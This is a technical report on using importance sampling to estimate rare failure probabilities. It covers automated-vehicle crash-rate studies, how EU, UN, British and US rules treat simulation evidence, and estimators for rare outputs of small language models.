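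The analyst can test for this by running the cheap model on failures that the full simulator has produced. Those failures must come from nominal runs or from a search that did not use the cheap model, or the result will be too favorable. A small number of failures provides weak evidence. If the cheap model flags 19 of 20 failures from nominal runs, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all such failures it would flag is 75% to 99.9%.

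## Estimating crash rates of automated vehicles from driving data

Importance weights correct for sampling from the proposal distribution, but not for errors in the nominal distribution. A team estimating the crash rate of a real driving program therefore has to start with data on how people drive.

### From recorded cut-ins to a nominal distribution

The usual source is *naturalistic driving data*, which are recordings of people driving as they normally would. Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, used recordings from a project in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The project equipped 2,842 vehicles and had logged 34.9 million miles by April 2015. In 98 of the cars, a camera system measured the distance to other vehicles and the position of the lane markings. The team turned these recordings into a nominal distribution as follows:

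1. Find every moment when another vehicle crossed the lane markings between 0.1 and 75 metres ahead of the recording car. There were 403,581.
2. Keep the cases in which the gap was shrinking, about 174,000.
3. Describe each by the speed of the vehicle cutting in, the gap, and the time to collision.
4. Take the reciprocals of the gap and the time to collision, so that dangerous cut-ins lie in the upper tail.
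5. Fit a distribution to each quantity.

The team used the observed frequencies for the speed. They fitted a Pareto distribution to 1/gap and an exponential distribution to 1/(time to collision), with a mean that falls as speed rises. At a given speed, the gap had little effect on the time to collision, so the model treats the two as independent.

### How the fitted tail changes the answer

Zhao and colleagues chose the exponential distribution for simplicity. A Pareto distribution fitted the times to collision about equally well, with only a 0.23% difference in a standard measure of fit. But two distributions that give similar probabilities for ordinary cut-ins can give very different probabilities for dangerous ones. The table assumes that 1/(time to collision) has a mean of 0.1 per second, and compares an exponential distribution with a generalized Pareto distribution that has the same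 mean and a shape parameter of 0.1.

| Time to collision below | Exponential | Pareto | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 13.5% | 13.4% | 1 |
| 2 s | 0.67% | 1.2% | 1.8 |
| 1 s | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 13 |
| 0.5 s | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 8.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 4,000 |

Among 174,000 cut-ins, the exponential distribution predicts about 8 below one second and the Pareto predicts 99, so the data can be used to tell which is closer. Below half a second, the Pareto predicts only 1.4, so even if it is correct, there is a 24% chance that the data contain none. If the driving program crashes only in cut-ins below half a second, using the exponential when the Pareto is correct makes the estimated crash rate 4,000 times too low.

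Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019), in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, point out that driving data often contain only typical behaviour. They model drivers who pursue safety and progress imperfectly, rather than fitting separate curves. They fitted this model to 80% of 74,449 cut-ins from the same Michigan project and compared it with the rest. The quantiles of the model and the data had a correlation of 0.92 for the time to collision and 0.98 for the gap. These correlations cover the whole range of the data, so they are weak evidence about cut-ins more dangerous than any in the recordings.

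### Accelerated evaluation of lane changes

Zhao and colleagues call their approach *accelerated evaluation*. They had first applied it to car following, and in a separate study they introduced importance sampling with hand-tuned parameters. In the 2016 lane-change study, they used the cross-entropy method to choose the parameters. They tested a simple vehicle model with adaptive cruise control and emergency braking, based on a 2011 Volvo.

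The proposal left the speed distribution unchanged, tilted the exponential distribution of 1/(time to collision), and replaced the Pareto distribution of 1/gap with an adjustable exponential. The team estimated the probabilities of a crash, a moderate-to-fatal injury, and a "conflict", in which the car gets alongside the other vehicle or within about 9 metres behind it. For conflicts, the search made short gaps more common and hardly changed the time to collision. For crashes, it mainly changed the time to collision, which triggers the emergency brake.

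| Event | Miles of ordinary driving | Miles of accelerated simulation | Stated acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 45,300 | 16.4 | 2,770 |
| Crash | 47.1 million | 4,020 | 11,700 |
| Injury | 47.0 million | 2,530 | 18,600 |

These are the distances needed for an 80% confidence interval of ±20%, which corresponds to a relative error of about 16%.

Most of the acceleration comes from how the paper counts miles. Importance sampling reduced the number of runs needed for the conflict estimate by a factor of 16, from 5,900 plain Monte Carlo runs to 364 weighted ones. A plain simulation could also skip the driving between cut-ins, but the paper counts each plain run as 7.64 miles, the average distance between such cut-ins on the road, and each weighted run as only the roughly 70 metres driven during the cut-in.

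The search also took about 3,000 runs (ten rounds of 100 runs for each of three speed ranges). Including them reduces the saving for conflicts to a factor of 1.8. Without counting the search, the number of runs for crashes falls by a factor of about 70 if each run covers the same distance as in the conflict test, and by about 140 if each covers twice that distance.

The simulated car crashed 4 to 11 times as often as the reported rate of lane-change crashes in the United States, despite its emergency brake. A 16% relative error requires about 41 crashes, and if that takes 47.1 million miles, the car crashes once per 1.15 million miles. Zhao and colleagues cite 240,000 to 610,000 reported lane-change crashes a year in the United States, where vehicles travelled 2.99 trillion miles in 2013. That is one crash per 5 to 12 million miles. Some simulated contacts would be too light to report, and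 the modelled car can brake but not steer away. The fitted distribution may also contain too many dangerous cut-ins, and more simulation would not correct that error.

### Six vehicles on a simulated highway

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) tested complete driving programs with hundreds of random inputs. Their simulator placed the car under test and five other vehicles on a 2-kilometre copy of Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California. One program drove mainly by lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The other used a neural network that also received rendered camera images, and its simulations took about 15 times as long.

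The team trained several neural networks to imitate human drivers, using videos of real highway traffic. They fitted a normal distribution to the 404 weights in the final layer and sampled from this distribution for each simulation, so the style of driving varied slightly. The other inputs were the starting positions, directions and speeds of the vehicles. In total, the inputs have roughly 500 dimensions, according to the paper.

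The team restricted the proposal to keep the importance weights stable with so many inputs. The cross-entropy search could shift the mean of each network weight by at most 0.01 and could not change the covariances of the network weights. The starting conditions had Beta distributions, which have a fixed range, and the search could adjust their parameters only between 1.5 and 7. Under the learned proposal, other vehicles boxed in the car under test, and the vehicles behind it were 20% faster.

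Failure meant that the smallest time to collision fell below a threshold. The paper's main result is that the learned proposals produced 2 to 20 times as many failures as plain Monte Carlo. For the lidar program, the estimates and standard errors were:

| Threshold | Plain, 1.3 million runs | Cross-entropy, 100,000 runs | Plain, 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 s | (1.24 ± 0.31) × 10⁻⁵ | (1.98 ± 0.89) × 10⁻⁵ | (2.0 ± 1.4) × 10⁻⁵ |
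| 0.15 s | (8.1 ± 0.8) × 10⁻⁵ | (6.6 ± 1.5) × 10⁻⁵ | (10.0 ± 3.2) × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.19 s | (1.33 ± 0.03) × 10⁻³ | (1.08 ± 0.10) × 10⁻³ | (1.32 ± 0.12) × 10⁻³ |
| 0.20 s | (1.86 ± 0.04) × 10⁻³ | (1.64 ± 0.14) × 10⁻³ | (1.85 ± 0.14) × 10⁻³ |

With 100,000 runs each, the cross-entropy estimates were more precise than the plain Monte Carlo estimates at the two rarer thresholds and no better at the other two. This comparison leaves out the 500,000 runs used in the cross-entropy search (100 rounds of 5,000). With all 600,000 runs, plain Monte Carlo would have had a relative error of about 37% at 0.14 seconds and 14% at 0.15 seconds, compared with 45% and 23% for the cross-entropy method. The search for the camera program was much smaller, with 20 rounds of 1,000 runs before a final sample of 50,000.

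### Chance or missed failures?

Three of the four cross-entropy estimates in the table are lower than those from 1.3 million plain runs. For the camera program, all four are 44% to 67% of the plain estimates, although the plain estimates came from only 50,000 runs.

Seven of the eight estimates are low, but this could easily be chance because the estimates are not independent. A run that fails at 0.14 seconds also fails at every higher threshold, so the four estimates for each program share samples and tend to be low or high together. The eight comparisons are therefore closer to two independent ones.

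The size of the differences is harder to attribute to chance. For each program, the largest gap between the two methods is about 2.5 standard errors. If the computed standard errors are right, the probability of a gap that large at one or more of the four thresholds is at most about 5% for either program, and at most about 1 in 400 for both.

The proposal may have missed a failure mode. It may also have been too specialized, because the search for the lidar program aimed at failures below 0.14 seconds. Near misses at 0.19 seconds may include other kinds of encounter that the proposal made rarer.

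The shape of the proposal is another possible cause. O'Kelly and colleagues report that the learned starting conditions had half the variance of the nominal ones. The nominal distribution was Beta(2, 2), and the symmetric Beta distribution with half its variance is Beta(4.5, 4.5). If either parameter is 4 or more, the mean squared weight is infinite when failures can occur near the corresponding end of the range. Both the estimate and its standard error then tend to be too small.

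The 1.3 million plain runs contain about 2,400 failures below 0.20 seconds. Computing each failure's weight under the learned proposal would show which kinds of failure the proposal samples too rarely.

### The OpenPilot evaluation

*Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) applied a different method to OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system made by Comma AI. The simulation again had six vehicles on a highway, this time with variable weather. Each run lasted at most ten seconds and counted as a failure if the time to collision fell below 0.1 seconds.

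The team first used multilevel splitting to find failures, then trained a normalizing flow on them and used the flow as the proposal. Splitting alone reduced the variance by up to a factor of ten compared with plain Monte Carlo, but was less efficient for events more common than one in 1,000. The flow produced about 1,000 times as many failures as plain sampling and reduced the variance by a factor of about 100. Plain Monte Carlo had as many runs as the flow and the splitting search combined, so the factor of 100 accounts for the runs used in the search.

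OpenPilot failed in about one run in 10,000, or once per 1,250 miles at roughly 20 metres per second. The failures formed four groups, which combined sun or rain with high or low relative speeds. In some failures, direct sunlight made the vision system's estimates of the car ahead uncertain, and the planning software did not account enough for that uncertainty and accelerated into the car. Testing either component alone could not have revealed this interaction.

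The rate of one failure per 1,250 miles comes from simulation and is not a crash rate on real roads. At that rate, the more than 10 million miles OpenPilot had driven by then would imply about 8,000 failures, yet Norden and colleagues note a lack of publicly discussed incidents. Human drivers supervise OpenPilot and can take over, and most cars that use it also have radar, which the simulator lacked. A time to collision below 0.1 seconds does not always end in a crash, and the simulated traffic and weather may have been more dangerous than what drivers encountered.

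### Changing traffic only at critical moments

Most moments of a drive do not affect whether a crash occurs, and changing the traffic at those moments only makes the importance weights more uneven. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, therefore changed the behaviour of other vehicles only at critical moments. They reported that this sped up testing by several orders of magnitude in a highway simulation.

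In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks to choose the dangerous manoeuvres. They removed the uncritical moments from the training data and joined up the few critical ones. They report evaluation 10³ to 10⁵ times faster than in ordinary traffic. They also tested a real automated vehicle on highway and urban test tracks, where it reacted to simulated traffic.

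Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, turn the approach into a test that an independent organization could run without access to the driving software. At each time step, the simulator does the following:

1. For each possible manoeuvre of each nearby vehicle, multiply its nominal probability by the estimated probability that it causes a crash. A model of a human driver stands in for the automated vehicle in this estimate.
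2. Add up the products for each vehicle. If every sum is zero, leave the traffic unchanged.
3. Otherwise, take the vehicle with the largest sum and make its dangerous manoeuvres more likely, in proportion to their products. All the other vehicles behave as usual.
4. Multiply the weight of the run by p/q for that vehicle's manoeuvre.

Dividing each product by the vehicle's sum approximates the ideal state-dependent proposal, with failure probabilities from the human driver model replacing the unknown ones. The paper describes the final proposal as a weighted average of this distribution and the nominal one. But its printed formula multiplies the first by 3,000 and omits the second, so the probabilities do not add up to 1. An outside tester would need the exact formula to reproduce the weights.

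The mixing proportions in the proposal strongly affect the importance weights. Suppose a nearby vehicle cuts in with probability 0.001 at each critical moment, and only the cut-in is dangerous. If the proposal is an equal mixture of nominal behaviour and the cut-in, each critical moment without a cut-in doubles the run's importance weight, so ten such moments multiply it by about 1,000. If the cut-in's share of the mixture is 1%, ten such moments raise the weight by only 11%, and cut-ins are still 11 times as common as in nominal traffic.

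The method is much less efficient for failures that a human driver would not have. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes involved neither unusual road conditions nor dangerous behaviour beforehand. If the human driver model predicts no danger at such a moment, the traffic stays nominal, and the test produces these crashes about as rarely as plain Monte Carlo does. The estimator is still unbiased as long as the proposal includes a share of the nominal distribution, but a typical estimate will be too low if such crashes make up much of the total.

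Unlike Zhao and colleagues, Liu and colleagues handle the tail of the nominal distribution by adding human errors to the simulated traffic. Each vehicle occasionally ignores one of its six nearest neighbours. The researchers then adjust the frequency of each kind of error, by a factor between 0.5 and 2 per round, until the simulated crash types match real crash statistics.

This ties the overall crash frequency to observations, but different mixtures of errors can produce the same crash statistics. Suppose two kinds of error each cause half of all rear-end crashes between human drivers. Raising the frequency of one by 50% and lowering the other by 50% leaves the total number of crashes the same. If the automated vehicle crashes only in response to one of these errors, its estimated crash rate can differ by a factor of three between mixtures that fit the statistics equally well.

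### Why stated accelerations differ so much

| Study and event | Failure probability | Stated gain | What the gain measures | Search included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, conflict | 0.7% | 2,770 | Miles | No |
| Zhao and colleagues, crash | 7 × 10⁻⁶ | 11,700 | Miles | No |
| Sarkar and Czarnecki, near-crash | 5.6 × 10⁻⁴ | About 10,000 | Speed-up over plain Monte Carlo | Unclear |
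| O'Kelly and colleagues | 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻³ | 2 to 20 | Number of failures | No |
| Norden and colleagues, flow | 10⁻⁴ | About 100 | Variance | Yes |

These figures depend heavily on how rare the failure is. A proposal with M/μ² = 10 needs 900 runs for a 10% relative error, whatever the failure probability. For the same error, plain Monte Carlo needs about 14,000 runs if that probability is 0.7%, and ten million if it is 10⁻⁵. A proposal of the same quality therefore reduces the number of runs by a factor of about 16 in the first case and 11,000 in the second.

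Having more random inputs reduces the gain from importance sampling, because the proposal distribution has to stay closer to the nominal one. Zhao and colleagues changed the distributions of only two inputs and could shift them a long way. O'Kelly and colleagues, with many more inputs, had to keep their proposal close to the nominal distribution, which limited how many more failures it could produce. Changing the behavior of one vehicle at a few critical moments avoids much of this problem, even when the traffic has many random inputs.

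The reported gain can depend more on the baseline than on the method. O'Kelly and colleagues also state a gain over real-world testing of 10 to 300 times the number of processors. With 100 processors the gain is 1,000 to 30,000, but importance sampling contributes only the factor of 2 to 20. The figure of 15 for Waymo's method similarly depended on an unusual baseline. For the conflict estimate of Zhao and colleagues, the gain is 2,770 when measured in miles, 16 when measured in runs, and 1.8 when the runs used in the search are included.

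Readers can check a stated gain using only s, the share of runs that fail under the proposal. If μ is the true failure rate, the average weight of those failures is μ/s, so their average squared weight is at least (μ/s)². Multiplying by s gives M ≥ μ²/s, where M is the average squared weight over all runs, with non-failures counted as zero. Reaching a 10% relative error therefore takes at least 100 × (1/s − 1) runs. When failures are still uncommon under the proposal, the number of runs cannot fall by a factor much larger than the factor by which the failure rate rises.

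In Sarkar and Czarnecki's near-crash test, the proposal distributions raised the share of failures from 0.056% to between 3% and 4%. A 10% relative error then requires at least 2,300 runs, compared with 178,000 for plain Monte Carlo. This reduces the number of runs by a factor of at most about 75, far below the stated 10,000.

The same limit applies to the lidar program of O'Kelly and colleagues. Their paper reports 3 to 10 times as many failures and a variance reduction of 2 to 16 times, but the true reduction cannot exceed about 10. A computed reduction of 16 is possible only if the weighted estimate was at least 20% below the plain one, so part of the apparent gain in precision came from an estimate that was probably too low.

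## What driving-safety standards and regulators accept as evidence

A manufacturer seeking approval in Europe can submit a crash rate estimated by importance sampling as part of its evidence. None of the rules and standards discussed below requires one, and European rules do not allow approval based on simulation alone.

### The European target

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, which covers fully automated vehicles such as driverless shuttles, has the clearest numerical target. Manufacturers set their own acceptance criteria, but a footnote suggests 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, based on EU accident data. Manufacturers may use another measure if it shows that the vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk", meaning no more risk than a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations.

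Test driving alone cannot confirm the suggested figure before launch. By the 3/N rule, it would take 30 million hours without a fatality, or 34 years for 100 vehicles running day and night. If one crash in 100 kills someone and the vehicle has 60 relevant encounters an hour, the limit is 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per encounter. Plain Monte Carlo simulation would need 600 million runs to estimate that rate with a 10% relative error. Importance sampling could greatly reduce the number of runs, but it cannot determine what share of crashes are fatal. If that share is one in 20, the limit is five times lower.

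Manufacturers must also show that the vehicle does not increase the risk in any safety-relevant scenario. A proposal that is ideal for estimating the total risk can be inefficient for estimating the risk in a single scenario. In the four-encounter example, one run from the zero-variance proposal gives the total exactly, but estimating the cut-in crashes alone to within 10% takes 400 runs, because only one run in five is a cut-in.

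The definition of failure also needs care, because the regulation does not require a vehicle to avoid every collision. If another car cuts in while the automated vehicle is closing on it at 60 km/h with its own occupants belted, the automated vehicle must avoid a collision only when the time to collision at that moment is above 1.64 seconds. The analyst should therefore report two figures, one for crashes the vehicle was required to avoid and one for all crashes, because the fatality target covers all of them.

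Simulation can support the case for approval, especially for scenarios that are difficult to stage on a track or road, but it cannot replace the physical tests listed in the regulation. The regulation does not mention importance sampling or any other rare-event method. It remains in force, and the European Commission (2026) amended it on 3 March 2026 to extend the safety-management duties to every organization that helps develop, build or deploy the driving system.

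### The UN rules

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale. A parallel Global Technical Regulation also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Both rely on a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is free of unreasonable risk.

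Neither is mainly a list of pass/fail tests, as the drafting group's Japanese co-chair explained in a session report summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. The draft Global Technical Regulation set no quantitative performance requirements, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must combine virtual, track and real-world testing, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) calls "multi-pillar validation", and virtual tools must meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission explained in an April 2026 paper on the draft regulation that even an assessor's confirmatory tests may be virtual if they stay within the simulation's proven scope.

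Much of the detail is still undecided in late 2026. A guidance document was due to go before the responsible working party in September, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), and a follow-up group meets in The Hague in December. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that separate talks on virtual testing in other UN vehicle rules have not settled credibility levels, uncertainties or safety margins. Those decisions will probably determine how much weight regulators give an importance-sampled estimate.

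It is also unclear when the rules will take effect. The Star's *UN adopts new driverless rules* (July 2026) put the date about a month away. That looks early for Regulation No. 185, because new regulations of its type normally take effect six months after formal notification.

### Industry standards, Britain and the United States

ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise without any fault, such as spray blinding a camera. The manufacturer chooses an acceptance criterion and derives testing targets from it. EU assessors must be competent in an earlier version of this standard. ISO 34502 provides a framework for scenario-based testing, in which the system should avoid collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. UL 4600 lists what a safety case for an autonomous product has to address. None of the three standards requires importance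 sampling or sets a single failure probability for all vehicles.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers, and the government has planned the full approval scheme for 2027. Britain also retains the EU's general conditions for simulation, titled *Conditions for the use of virtual testing methods*. They cover structural models and load assumptions, so they suit strength calculations better than simulations of random traffic.

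According to Sidley, the United States had no federal regulation specific to automated driving systems as of March 2026. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the general safety standards, which by law must be specific and objective. A probability that depends on a traffic model would fit poorly into such a standard. NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, asked for comments on the draft UN rules, but Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not adopt them.

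| Instrument | Probability of harm | Role of simulation | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Suggests 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour | Supporting evidence, never the only evidence | In force, amended in March |
| UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation | No numerical limit in the draft | One of three kinds of testing | Adopted in June, guidance in preparation |
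| ISO 21448 | Manufacturer sets the criterion | Permitted | Published in 2022 |
| ISO 34502 | No common limit | Permitted | Published in 2022 |
| UL 4600 | No common limit | Permitted within a safety case | Third edition, 2023 |
| British Automated Vehicles Act | As safe as careful and competent drivers | Depends on detailed rules | Full scheme planned for 2027 |
| US federal rules | None for automated driving | Manufacturer's choice | Self-certification |

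### The credibility assessment

Before simulation results can count toward EU approval, the manufacturer has to show that the simulation is credible. It documents the following work in a "simulation handbook":

1. Store every version of the simulation software that produced approval data, and make each result traceable to its version.
2. Show that the people who validate and use the simulation are competent.
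3. Document the data behind the models and the data that the simulation produces. For models with random elements, state the variance and make exact reruns possible.
4. Set out the purpose of the simulation, its assumptions and limits, and how closely it has to match reality.
5. Check the code, estimate numerical errors, and find the inputs that affect the results most.
6. Compare the simulation with physical measurements, such as detection rates, speeds and times to collision.
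7. Estimate the uncertainty in the inputs, parameters and structure of the models, carry it through to the results, and add safety margins where needed.

The approval authority then reviews the handbook and may carry out physical tests. Siemens, a software supplier, says it worked through each step for automated valet parking with the Dutch vehicle authority and the European Commission's research centre.

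### What an assessor could object to

The assessor might first object that the manufacturer chose a favourable nominal distribution. EU rules require evidence, such as driving data and accident records, for such assumptions, and recommend not limiting critical scenarios to values already observed. Importance sampling makes alternatives easy to test because the analyst can replace p in the weights without running new simulations. In the hundred-run example, if hard braking were twice as common on real roads, its weight would double, and the estimate would rise from 1.04 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.9 × 10⁻⁵. The check works only if the proposal also suits the alternative distribution.

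A simulator can also match ordinary driving well and still be wrong where failures occur. In the earlier cut-in example, 1/(time to collision) had an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.1 per second. Suppose the real car crashes in every cut-in with a time to collision below 1 second, but the simulated car brakes slightly too well and crashes only below 0.9 seconds. The estimated crash probability is then a third of the true one. The same 0.1-second error in a 5-second threshold changes the share of cut-ins below it by only 4%, so a comparison based mostly on ordinary cut-ins would not reveal the problem.

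Track tests check more directly whether simulated failures also happen in reality. The analyst can choose 20 failing runs at random, with probabilities proportional to their importance weights, and stage them with soft targets. If 15 also end in a collision, about 75% of the simulated failure probability comes from failures that also occur on the track, with a 95% confidence interval of 51% to 91%. The team also has to stage some simulated near misses, because the 20 runs exclude any real crashes that the simulator classifies as safe.

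Another objection is that an estimate applies only to the software version tested. If the proposal does not depend on the driving program's behaviour, the analyst can run a new version on the same encounters with the same weights. The requirement for exact reruns makes this easier. But if the developers used those encounters to improve the program, the new estimate will be too low, and the analyst needs a fresh sample. Even a fresh sample from the old proposal may miss a failure mode that the update introduced.

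Other objections need different evidence:

| Objection | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|
| The proposal may miss a way of failing | The weights of failures that a separate team found, and enough nominal runs to limit the missed probability |
| The manufacturer may have chosen the lowest of several estimates | A plan filed with the authority before the final sample, stored random seeds, and every estimate made |
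| A crash is not the same as a death | An injury model fitted to accident data, with results for several assumed fatality shares |
| The simulation covers only part of the risk | Separate evidence on hazards such as poor maintenance, cyberattacks and lost contact with remote operators |

An assessor who has the sampled inputs and the formulas for p and q can check the weights without the simulator, so an error in the reweighting is easier to find than an error in the simulator's physics.

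### The precedent from aviation

Aviation offers a precedent for relying heavily on simulated encounters. Developers evaluated the collision-avoidance system ACAS X on encounters drawn from statistical models of air traffic, and also flight-tested it. The US standards body RTCA issued the system's technical standard in 2018.

This precedent supports encounter models more than importance weights. In the larger of the two ACAS X simulation studies mentioned earlier, the reported rate corresponds to about 27,000 near mid-air collisions. That count gives a relative error of 0.6%, so estimating that rate precisely did not require weighting. An encounter model saves most of the computation by starting each run shortly before two aircraft come close, and the analyst then multiplies the result by how often such encounters occur. Kim and Kochenderfer's 2016 cross-entropy work was research into making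 these estimates more efficient.

Aviation analysts also use a *risk ratio*, the collision probability with the system divided by the probability without it. If 2 in 10,000 encounters end in a collision with the system and 20 in 10,000 do without it, the ratio is 0.1. Errors in the mix of encounters affect this ratio, but errors in how often encounters occur cancel out. The EU definition of unreasonable risk is also a comparison, so a manufacturer could run a model of a human driver on the same weighted encounters as its own vehicle, though the result would then depend on the driver model too.

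### What developers publish

Aurora, which develops automated trucks, published its safety case framework in 2021, and Waymo described its own approach in 2023. Both documents explain how the safety argument is structured, but neither gives a reweighted crash rate that outsiders could check. Waymo has also published comparisons between its software and a model of an attentive human driver in simulated conflicts, and crash rates from its driverless service. The weighted estimate by Waymo's engineers, described earlier, is not a crash rate for that service.

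### Is a reweighted rate good enough?

The main argument for a reweighted rate is that a manufacturer has few other ways to estimate how often very rare crashes will happen before it deploys a vehicle. A new vehicle has no fleet to drive 30 million hours, and a major software update can make earlier hours less relevant. DNV's call for quantified statements supports this argument.

Critics can answer that the result depends too much on the assumptions. In the earlier cut-in example, two plausible tails for the nominal distribution gave probabilities that differed by a factor of 4,000. An approval based on the lower figure would mostly reflect the choice of tail. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* makes the broader point that the new UN rules are a beginning and not the definitive validation of the technology.

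The critics have the stronger case against using a reweighted rate as the sole basis for approval. But physical tests also rely on assumptions. The EU lane-keeping test can be as short as five minutes, so a pass is weak evidence about a rate per million hours unless the assessor assumes that the test is representative of real roads. The assumptions behind a reweighted estimate are at least explicit, and the estimate can help compare two software versions even when its absolute value is doubtful.

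Monitoring after launch can test some of those assumptions. Under the EU regulation, manufacturers must report every year and show that performance on the road is consistent with the pre-approval assessment. Fatalities are too rare for an early check, because a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour implies only 0.1 expected deaths in the first million hours. The manufacturer should therefore predict the rate of a more common event as well, such as a time to collision below one second, using a separate sample aimed at that event. If it predicts one per 10,000 hours, a million hours should produce about 100, and a count of 150 would show that the prediction was too low. A count near 100 would support the accuracy of the traffic model and simulator for near misses, but fatal crashes may come from different kinds of encounter.

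## Applying the method to language models and AI agents

A language model can fail because it receives an unusual prompt, or because it gives an unusual answer to an ordinary one. The model writes in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores to probabilities, and draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. At temperature zero, it takes the highest-scoring token instead, so the same prompt always produces the same answer.

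An analyst can therefore estimate two different probabilities:

- **Over prompts:** the prompt is random and the model is deterministic. The nominal distribution p describes the prompts.
- **Over answers:** the prompt is fixed and the model answers at random. The nominal distribution p is the model itself.

A model's failure rate in use is the average failure probability across real prompts. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 leads to a failure 1% of the time, and every other prompt does so with probability 10⁻⁸. The overall rate is then about 10⁻⁶, and 99% of it comes from the dangerous prompts. An analyst who measures the failure probability of each of 300 random prompts, however precisely, has a 97% chance of missing the dangerous prompts entirely, and will then report a rate a hundred times too low.

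### Random prompts to a deterministic model

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied how likely a random prompt was to cause a "failure", which they defined as the model scoring one particular target token highest as the next token. They used three small models, with one, two and four layers. The prompts were random strings of 21 to 34 tokens from eight recipes, such as hexadecimal characters, English words and fragments of Python code.

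"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" uses 4.3 billion random prompts for each model and prompt distribution to compute reference probabilities, then selects up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could use about 65,536 model calls per target. With that many calls, plain Monte Carlo would produce an average of only 0.66 hits even for the most likely targets, those near 10⁻⁵.

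Their first importance sampler tilts each position of the prompt separately:

q_i(x) ∝ p_i(x) exp(s_i(x)/T)

Here s_i(x) estimates how much token x at position i raises the target's score, and the constant T sets the strength of the tilt. The sampler gets s_i from the model's gradients, averaged over earlier prompts, and updates it after each of 256 batches. It computes each batch's weights from a proposal fixed before that batch, so the estimate stays unbiased.

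Tilting each position separately fails when tokens matter only in combination. Suppose the target appears when the last two tokens are the same, and each is equally likely to be any of 100 tokens. Averaged over the other position, every token is equally likely to produce the target, so there is no basis for tilting either position's distribution.

The second sampler tilts whole prompts, with q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(M(x)/T), where M(x) is the target's score. Nobody can draw from this distribution directly, so the sampler takes a random walk through prompts, replacing one token at a time. The weight is exp(−M(x)/T) times an unknown constant, which the sampler estimates from the same walk. The result is

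μ̂ = Σ I(xᵢ) exp(−M(xᵢ)/T) / Σ exp(−M(xᵢ)/T)

This is self-normalized importance sampling, which gave an estimate three times too high in the earlier normal example. A walk that stays among high-scoring prompts misses the ordinary prompts that should make up most of the denominator. Wu and Hilton report, however, that most of their error came from other steps.

Both samplers had smaller average errors at every model size than *extrapolation*, which estimates the probability of the rare output from the model's internal activations on ordinary prompts. The position-by-position sampler did best on the one-layer model, while the random walk did best on the four-layer model, perhaps because larger models depend more on combinations of tokens.

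The comparison favoured the samplers in one respect, since they needed a separate budget for each target, while extrapolation reused one set of 65,536 prompts for all targets.

### When the estimate is exactly zero

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate μ̂ of a probability μ by the Itakura–Saito loss, μ/μ̂ − log(μ/μ̂) − 1, which is infinite if μ̂ is zero. Many of their estimates were zero, so they replaced every μ̂ with aμ̂ᶜ + b, and fitted a, b and c to targets with known probabilities. An estimate of zero then became b, a reasonable guess for a token the sampler could not find. An analyst studying a single failure of unknown probability has no known probabilities to fit these constants to.

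Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, dropped this calibration. Both importance samplers then often returned zero for the rarest targets, because they had found no prompt that produced the token. To compare such estimates, the paper uses a score that remains finite at zero:

μ^(α−2) × ∫ from μ to μ̂ of (t − μ)(t + ε)^(−α) dt

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero, and α sets how much more heavily the score penalizes low estimates than high ones. With α = 1.5, it penalizes errors in the two directions about equally. With α = 2, the score is the Itakura–Saito loss apart from ε.

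| Estimate | Penalty, α = 1.5 | Penalty, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 times too high | 59 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 times too low | 59 | 990 |
| Zero, when μ is 10⁻⁷ | 330 | 300,000 |

The penalty for a zero depends mostly on ε, so the samplers' scores mainly measure how often they returned zero. The next table gives results for the four-layer model. The first column converts Wu and Hilton's average squared error in the logarithm to a typical error factor, and the other two give average penalties from Parulekar and Liu.

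| Method | Typical error, calibrated | Uncalibrated, α = 1.5 | Uncalibrated, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-walk sampler | factor of 5.3 | 380 | 279,000 |
| Position-by-position sampler | factor of 7.5 | 707 | 538,000 |
| Extrapolation | factor of 9.3 | 47 | 857 |
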